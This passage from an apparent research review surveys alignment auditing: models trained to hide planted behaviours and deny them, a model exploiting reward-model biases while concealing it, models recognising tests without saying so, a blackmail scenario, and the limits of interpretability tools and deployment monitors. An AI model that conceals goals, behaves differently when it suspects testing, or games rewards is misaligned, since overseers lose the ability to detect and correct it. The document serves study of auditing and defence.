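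Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked. Document-trained models did so on about 51% of test prompts, and conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models further, either by having them imitate evasive answers or with a stricter method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. KTO cut the confession rates to about 2% and 1%. Combining the behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 models.

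The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of audited model and configuration, 11,648 in total.

The most successful tools were three black-box techniques for getting a model out of its usual role. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. In the "scaffolded" version of each technique, a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts and the auditor received all the results.

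| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tricks without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

How much white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On document-trained models that had learned to imitate evasive answers, the five white-box tools raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the corresponding conversation-trained models, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models trained with KTO, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones.

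The most useful white-box tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a steering vector made from prompts that elicit confessions. SAEs gave little benefit on any class of model, though they sometimes helped with a particular behaviour. For example, one group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with SAE latents, some of which related to AI governance. But it found the behaviour in 14 audits with activation oracles and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

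The black-box tools' lead also has limits. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in over 80% of audits of document-trained models, probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write more of them. Its gains on conversation-trained models were modest. When those models had also been through KTO, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points, which gives little reason to expect either kind of tool to expose a model that hides its flaws well.

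### Good evidence that agents fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without involving the auditor, whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Auditing agents often underuse the tools they are given. In two thirds of the audits where unscaffolded text completion was available, the auditor never used it. When the auditor prefilled responses, it tended to supply words the audited model would probably have written anyway.

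A tool can also distract the auditor. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time following these up. Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program, also distracted the auditor, which questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone.

The auditor sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis even when it saw relevant evidence. In models that faked solutions to programming problems, SAE latents pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. It made the same kind of mistake with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly excitable during a conversation, and the auditor mistook this for sycophancy.

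The gap may therefore reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5 as much as those of the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that it could narrow as agents improve, and much stronger agents are now available. But better agents would also ask better questions in ordinary chat, so it isn't obvious that they would improve audits with white-box tools more than audits by chat alone.

### Pando: when models won't explain themselves

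A white-box tool can seem to help an audit when it only prompted the auditor to ask a question that would have worked without the tool. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate this effect from what the tool itself contributes. They trained 720 small models, all based on Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. For example, a model might break a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

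One third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to give a confident but false explanation based on facts the rule did not use. The rest had no training in explaining themselves. The auditor saw ten cases with the model's decisions and one tool's output for them. It then wrote down the rule, and a second language model applied the rule as the auditor wrote it to 90 new cases.

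Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. If an ideal auditor makes the best possible use of everything available, the gain in accuracy from adding the tool is at most

√(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about a new decision to what the auditor can learn from the ten cases, the explanation and the facts of the new case. If *I* is 0.02, the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If a truthful explanation reveals the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can improve accuracy.

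The table shows the percentage of new cases predicted correctly.

| Added to the ten cases | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

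When explanations were truthful, reading them worked best. When they were false or missing, only gradients and relevance patching helped, by about 3 to 5 points. The gradient method measures how much a small change in each fact's embedding would shift the model's preference between "yes" and "no". Relevance patching comes from research on finding circuits, but here it also only scored each fact by its effect on the decision, so both methods worked as input attribution. No tool that was mechanistic in the narrow sense gave a reliable benefit.

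In one of the three decision tasks, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, 19% for gradients, and 0.1% for SAE latents chosen by their gradients. The SAE learned its dictionary from general text, so it may have had no latents for a rule that the model learned afterwards.

The gain from relevance patching is also less impressive when compared with a simple program that uses only the ten cases. The program tries decision rules of the right form and takes a majority vote among those that fit. It scored 77.1% on models with no explanation training and 78.5% on those with false explanations. It had an unfair advantage because it was given the rule's form, but its success suggests that the auditor could have inferred more from the ten cases. Relevance patching was much better at identifying which facts mattered than at helping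 the auditor recover exact thresholds. With rules that used four facts, every method scored only 57–61%.

Zhong and colleagues then had an AI agent try to improve the auditor. The agent ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours and improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

### Black-box audits depend on what models say

Pando fixes in advance whether a model's explanations are true. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) instead measured how often models spontaneously revealed a planted bias. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three medical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or recommending low doses for Asian patients. The training covered only the final answers, so the researchers did not script the models' written reasoning.

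An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models. For each model, the researchers also measured the share of biased answers whose reasoning openly relied on the bias. This share had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the success of audits that used only black-box methods, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. Some of the correlation may reflect differences between the three biases, since auditors found the racial one most easily and the age one least easily. Even so, it fits the results from Pando. Black-box audits work well largely because models' outputs tend to reveal the hidden behaviour, and they may fail when the outputs don't.

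White-box tools did not help reliably. SAE latents, steering towards honesty and a method for reading tokens from activations all improved audits of the racial bias, but steering made audits of the age bias worse.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who also has the model from before the suspicious training can look for what changed, an approach known as model diffing. For each token of some ordinary text, the simplest white-box version computes

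δ = *h*(after training) − *h*(before training)

where *h* is the activation at a chosen layer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged this difference over 10,000 random web texts, using only the first five tokens of each. They converted the average into related words and also used it as a steering vector. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe.

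An AI agent with these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as an agent that could only chat with both models, and more than 30 times as good at identifying details. This is among the largest advantages from access to internals in any audit experiment, though it comes from subtracting averages, which doesn't require understanding how the model works.

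A method that uses only the models' outputs has since done better. Kocher and colleagues compared the scores the two models give to every possible next token. At each of 30 positions in 1,000 texts, they noted the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most, then found which tokens came up most often. These tokens were more relevant to the training than those from activation differences, and they helped an AI auditor more.

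They also tried the method on a public copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game, based on Llama 3.3 70B. A single run found tokens, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), related to at least a third of the 52 biases. An auditor would know to investigate Kotlin, but would still have to discover what the model does with it. The method needs the full list of token scores, which companies that sell access to a model may not provide.

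Results on AuditBench follow a similar pattern. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a white-box method that keeps only the main direction of the change in weights. The method greatly improved audits of document-trained models but barely helped with conversation-trained ones. A black-box method that amplifies differences in token scores did equally well and could also work without the earlier model.

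SAEs have done no better when the auditor has only the models' written answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of describing how pairs of models differed in their answers to 1,000 real user prompts. One method passed the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looked for latents that fired more often for one of the pair. The other had a language model describe the differences directly. The descriptions were about equally accurate, but those from the SAE were more literal. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the SAE method described a difference as more vertical bars and hyphens, while the language model described it as more tables.

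Both methods missed a planted tendency to assume that the user is a woman. The assumption never showed up in the answers to these prompts, so no method limited to those answers could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think access to internals could plausibly have revealed it.

Access to a model's weights can help auditors find hidden behaviour without explaining how the model works. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a small number of a model's parameters to make hidden behaviours more noticeable. The method distinguished models with a planted behaviour from otherwise identical models without it, which prefilling and changing the persona failed to do.

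### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Minder and colleagues interpret their own results pessimistically. A model trained only on documents about cake seems to carry a constant bias towards cake, even when it reads about something else. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed this bias. Tools that detect such biases could therefore do well on model organisms but badly on a flaw that developed gradually during broad training.

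Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any discussion of military matters, in two small models with about a billion parameters each. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely, and no method was consistently the easiest or hardest to audit. Mixing in ordinary data sometimes made a quirk easier to find.

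Quirks were much harder to find when they were built into the model's normal training instead of added at the end. They were also much harder to find after distillation, in which a new model learns the quirk from the answers of a model that already has it. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. The best results also generally required the earlier version of the model. A company has earlier versions of its own models, but a comparison with them would show thousands of intended changes along with any flaw.

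Unrealistic training doesn't always favour white-box tools. Wang and colleagues found that Pando's models had lost some of their general chat ability, and that their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. When they retrained 80 of the models more gently, the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional next token from a middle layer, improved most on the models that had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but some of the failures in Pando could come from damage to the models. AuditBench's document-trained models probably give an advantage to text completion, a black-box method, because it repeats the format of their training.

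A better check is to study behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising mistakes in models' answers to mostly real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused it.

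They then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, SAEs or natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. None of these tools improved the predictions for either model tested. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, far more capable than AuditBench's auditor, and replacing it with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference. Weak agents therefore probably don't fully explain the poor results of white-box tools. Barez and colleagues also call it an open challenge for AI agents to get exceptional gains from mechanistic tools.

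Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tool had done better on planted flaws because a planted flaw often appears in the activations as an out-of-place concept, such as reward models in the middle of a recipe. A natural mistake is usually caused by something in the prompt, like the word "max", whose presence in the activations is unsurprising. The tools' output generally included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the link between them. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

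This experiment didn't test the link between a cause and its effect, which circuit analysis is supposed to provide. It also didn't allow steering or activation patching, which would have come close to running the prompt edit itself. In practice, nobody would need a white-box tool for these cases, because a full investigation by editing prompts costs only one or two dollars. Such tools would be most valuable where no edit can settle the question, for instance when a model may have behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier cases as a bad sign for these harder ones.

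## Turning activations into words: natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens

If a model represents that it may be in a test but its output doesn't mention this, researchers have to look for the representation in its activations. A linear probe finds only a property that researchers have already chosen, and an SAE's latents come without labels. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that produce words directly. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) generates a short description of an activation. The Jacobian lens ranks single words by how much the activation increases the model's tendency to output them, immediately or later.

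### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced an SAE's latents with English text. Their NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation at a place in its prompt where there would normally be a word, and writes four or five snippets of text describing it.
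2. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs a vector.

If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the rebuilt vector, training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors.

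Unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, because they had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. After this step, the NLA explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%, while a penalty kept the verbaliser close to its original writing style.

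### Why the descriptions need not be true

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. It doesn't have to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the preliminary training, the explanations turned to gibberish while the reconstructions improved.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words such as "sorry", and that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. Replacing the second part with a false purpose would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt vector.

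Training can also fail to reward true information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing up, down, left and right. If the rebuilt vector must also have length 1, the best guess without a description has an expected squared error of 2. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out up and down, but left and right cancel out when averaged. The lowest possible expected error is therefore still 2, and the verbaliser gets no extra reward for the description.

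Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that training somewhat favours true claims. Deleting true claims about the input text hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the pattern was noisy. Deleting false claims related to the text also hurt more than deleting unrelated ones, which fits Šekrst and Geld's view that training rewards closeness rather than accuracy. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that trained NLAs were poor at telling true accounts of an activation from false ones. This is probably because two descriptions that differ in one claim are nearly the same text, so the reconstructor turns them into nearly the same vector.

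### What the descriptions contain

The descriptions carry a lot of information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 five tests with known answers, and scores on all five improved with training. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably have done well on all five tests, so they don't show that anyone needs an NLA for such tasks.

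A stronger example comes from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it, and often before the prompt gave any plausible clue. The researchers suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

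They also edited descriptions to test whether the words corresponded to anything the model used. In a rhyming couplet that Opus 4.6 would normally end with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version and used the difference as a steering vector. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The descriptions can therefore identify directions that affect behaviour, but as Šekrst and Geld note, this doesn't establish that the direction is a belief about rewards. The same edit could instead change a representation of the instructions.

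### Invented details

Lek and colleagues checked four NLAs that Anthropic released for models with published weights. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. When one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the NLA produced several names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

These percentages probably overstate the problem, because an unsupported claim can still be true of the model. If the activations encode a plan to write "rabbit", a correct description of that plan may have no support in the text so far. But the invented names are plainly wrong, and claims about the model's internal state are much harder to check than claims about the text.

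Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because themes and recurring claims were more often accurate in their tests, which covered only claims about the input text. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, a combined measure of unsupported claims and writing defects rose as reconstruction improved.

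Their proposed fix, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it use the description to remove the noise. The word "horizontal" then helps by ruling out some of the activations the noisy copy might have come from. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims, although it can still reward them.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, took a more direct approach. For the last 50 rounds of training, they used a language model to check claims, rewarding those it could verify and penalising false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate, but the descriptions became vague when the researchers did it throughout training. They also found that the NLAs soon got better at revealing which methods a model used for maths problems and when a book was written,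 then got worse at both with further training, while reconstruction kept improving. According to *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), better reconstruction of activations doesn't necessarily lead to better reconstruction of behaviour either.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic used NLAs to look for cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts. They counted the model as aware of a test in a transcript if the NLA description of any of these tokens referred to one. The grader that judged the descriptions agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

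The NLA measure exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions at Anthropic, both conversations about designing evaluations. Under the 50-token rule, even rare mistakes matter, because if one description in a thousand were a false alarm, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts by accident.

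The researchers also tried to change the model's awareness of being tested. Steering towards this awareness raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations they used, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. Random error alone is unlikely to produce this pattern. But the NLA could be detecting that a prompt looks artificial, and Šekrst and Geld point out that a measure of artificiality would respond to the same changes as a measure of the model's belief that it is in a test.

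The measure also missed some of the model's awareness of being tested. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 tokens usually did not include the short passage that mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the measure as a way to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is in one. They acknowledge that a linear probe or a follow-up question to the model might also work.

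### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model from the 2025 auditing game, which exploits supposed biases in reward models and hides that it does so. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers compared the same agent with different tools:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
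|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |
| Only the part containing the planted documents | No gain | No reliable gain |

The most impressive result is that agents succeeded without training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, the model added chocolate, and the NLA's descriptions linked this to known reward-model biases. The SAE had latents for individual biases but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of the biases.

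Some of the researchers' choices favoured the NLA. They trained it on activations from just before the middle of the model, because earlier work had found the relevant feature there. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which seems fair but makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

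NLAs can also work on modified models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to fine-tuned copies of the models they were built for. The copies gave hints about a secret word but never said it, and the NLAs' descriptions named it at 14–27% of positions. Rewriting of nearby text, a common concern about such methods, therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a language model might guess the word from the hints.

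NLAs have done worse on mistakes that nobody planted. They were among the tools that failed to improve predictions in Karvonen and colleagues' prompt-editing experiments. The agent used the descriptions, and some helped, for instance by revealing that the model had memorised something, but others misled the agent, and the two effects cancelled out. Claude Fable 5 spent a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, but the results did not improve.

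Using a stronger model can also reduce the need for an NLA. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the questions, it did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. From the text alone, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B. Someone who only wanted the answers could therefore use the stronger model, though the descriptions could still show an auditor what Qwen3-8B had picked up.

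NLAs also require a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens is much cheaper. It reads a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer:

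logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*))

Here *W* is the unembedding, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result shows what the model would output next if the remaining layers added nothing. This works fairly well in late layers, but in earlier ones it often gives meaningless words, because a model may represent the same concept by different directions at different depths.

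Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a matrix that stands in for the remaining layers. For layer *ℓ*, the matrix is

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Each entry of *J* measures how much a tiny change in one number at layer *ℓ* would change one number at the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts, every token position *t* and every position *t*′ from *t* onwards. Later positions are included because a model may store a concept at one position and mention it several words later. A derivative from a single prompt would mix up the concept with how the model was using it in that prompt, and averaging removes much of the prompt-specific part.

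A toy model with two numbers in its residual stream shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. Suppose the output weights read "legs" from the first number and "spider" from the second, but a middle layer stores "spider" in the first. If that layer's activation is (*x*₁, *x*₂), the later layers subtract *x*₁ from the first number and add it to the second, giving (0, *x*₁ + *x*₂), so *J* has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). For the activation *h* = (1, 0), the logit lens gives "legs", while the J-lens applies the output weights to *Jh* = (0, 1) and gives "spider".

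*J-Space* (2026) describes a small reproduction on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens gave "spider" only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22–24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

Gurnee and colleagues also considered the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. It tended to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps. They found the ordinary logit lens more useful, and it recovered much of the same structure as the J-lens, though somewhat less reliably. A developer who needs to read only late layers may therefore gain little from the J-lens.

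### Do the words affect the answer?

Each word in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction, so researchers can swap one concept for another. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider". Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

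A swap might work only because the "ant" direction already contains part of the "6" direction. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answers directly. The concept swap took effect earlier in the network, which suggests that the model first represents the animal and then works out the number.

The researchers call the set of activations that a few J-lens directions can make up the J-space. About 25 directions are active at once in a typical activation, and together they never account for more than 10% of its variance. To see how much this small part matters, the researchers represented each intermediate concept by a probe built without the J-lens and split the probe in two. They then repeated the swaps on 90 questions:

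| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| Part of the probe inside the J-space | 61% |
| Part of the probe outside it | 28% |
| Part outside it, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the part outside the J-space affected the answer mainly by changing the part inside it. Since the J-lens is built from effects on the model's output, its directions were likely to be good at changing that output. It is more surprising that they also change intermediate steps towards an answer that do not appear in the output.

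### A shared workspace for reasoning?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space works like the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the human brain. In that theory, most processing happens in separate specialised systems, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where many systems can use it for reasoning and speech.

Several experiments support part of the comparison. Swapping France for China in the model's activations could change its answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as if different parts of the model used the same representation. Across 16 types of question, however, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials at ordinary strength and 101 at double strength.

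The workspace also seems unnecessary for routine tasks. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped Spanish for French in the workspace. When they asked it to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice exams were almost unaffected, while performance on translation and summarising fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, perhaps because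 it could keep intermediate results in its written output.

The name "workspace" is less clearly justified. The researchers point out that a transformer has no obviously separate specialised systems and no loops within a single pass through its layers. *J-Space* summarises a commentary by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, who helped develop the theory, and Lionel Naccache. They see strong evidence that information in the J-space is available for many uses, but stress differences from the brain. None of this shows that the model has experiences, and the lens's practical value doesn't depend on the comparison with the brain.

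### The lens in audits, and later improvements

In the blackmail scenario, words such as "leverage", "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words related to tests, the share of responses that openly mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 responses. This resembles the earlier steering results for the same model and has a similar weakness. Removing the direction for "fake" may also stop the model from writing that word, and the change in its written reasoning could then affect what it does.

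The J-lens also produced "reward" and "bias" for a version of the auditing-game model with the planted objective, even on ordinary prompts such as a request for a banana bread recipe. It produced neither word for a version without the objective, and the logit lens produced neither for the version with it. This is a promising way to find leads, although an auditor would have to notice those two words in a list of 25 that mostly describes an ordinary chatbot.

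Some readouts make no sense, and many concepts have no single-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) introduced an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group and combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor readouts. It also adopts a better way of calculating the derivatives from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, and it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe this result as preliminary.

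Outside researchers have also studied why the Jacobian lens works. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that it favours what they call coherent features, which are roughly directions along which small changes grow consistently through the later layers. On open models, the lens found these features better than standard baselines did. The researchers take no position on whether such features form a global workspace.

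### Content or mechanism?

An NLA turns a whole activation into a paragraph without dividing it into parts, and its verbaliser is itself a large network that nobody understands, so it is not a mechanistic tool in the narrow sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it "fundamentally a black box, non-mechanistic method". It may add inferences that the activation doesn't contain, and it can't show which algorithm the model uses. Its success in the auditing benchmark is therefore evidence that access to activations helps with auditing, not that reverse engineering does.

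The J-lens is closer to the boundary. Its list of words only reports content, but researchers can swap the words to test what they do, just as Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at later layers, and patching confirmed that order. This is part of a mechanistic explanation, because it identifies the intermediate results and when the model uses them. It doesn't explain how the layers add or multiply, which Nanda and colleagues could explain for the modular addition network. The J-lens also doesn't show how concepts relate, since "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear only as separate entries in a list.

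Some computations do not appear in the list. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When they asked the model how long a line was, the numbers appeared. They acknowledge that a misaligned behaviour could also become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space.

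## Monitoring deployed models and investigating incidents

An alignment audit can take hours for a single model, but a monitor has to check every conversation a model has with users, often quickly enough to stop a harmful answer before anyone sees it. The monitor therefore has to use very little compute per token and raise few false alarms. It also has to stay accurate when people write things unlike its training examples.

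### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor detects 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

true alerts = 0.99 × 100 = 99

false alerts = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 9,999

Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,100 alerts are real. For half of them to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 10,000. This is harder when conversations are long, because the monitor has more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one passage in 10,000 and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 1% of 100-passage conversations.

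A second check can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose a cheap probe raised those alerts, and a language model then reads only the flagged conversations, again catching 99% of the true cases and wrongly flagging 1% of the others. About 98 true alerts and 100 false ones remain. If the language model costs one cent per conversation, the second check costs about $101, compared with $10,000 for reading everything.

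The second check can't catch a harmful conversation that the probe missed, so developers usually set a low threshold for the probe to flag a conversation. The calculation also assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the language model repeated a fifth of the probe's false alarms, about 2,000 of them would remain.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

A probe takes little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

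In 2025 Anthropic reported that linear probes did about as well as separate classifiers 2% the size of the monitored model. With better training, a probe built by Cunningham and colleagues blocked recorded attacks almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

One system combines a probe with a Haiku classifier to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe scores every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the classifier also reads the exchange, and the system averages the two scores with nearly equal weights. The average works better than either score alone, probably because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two classifiers that both read text agree with each other more than the probe and the classifier do.

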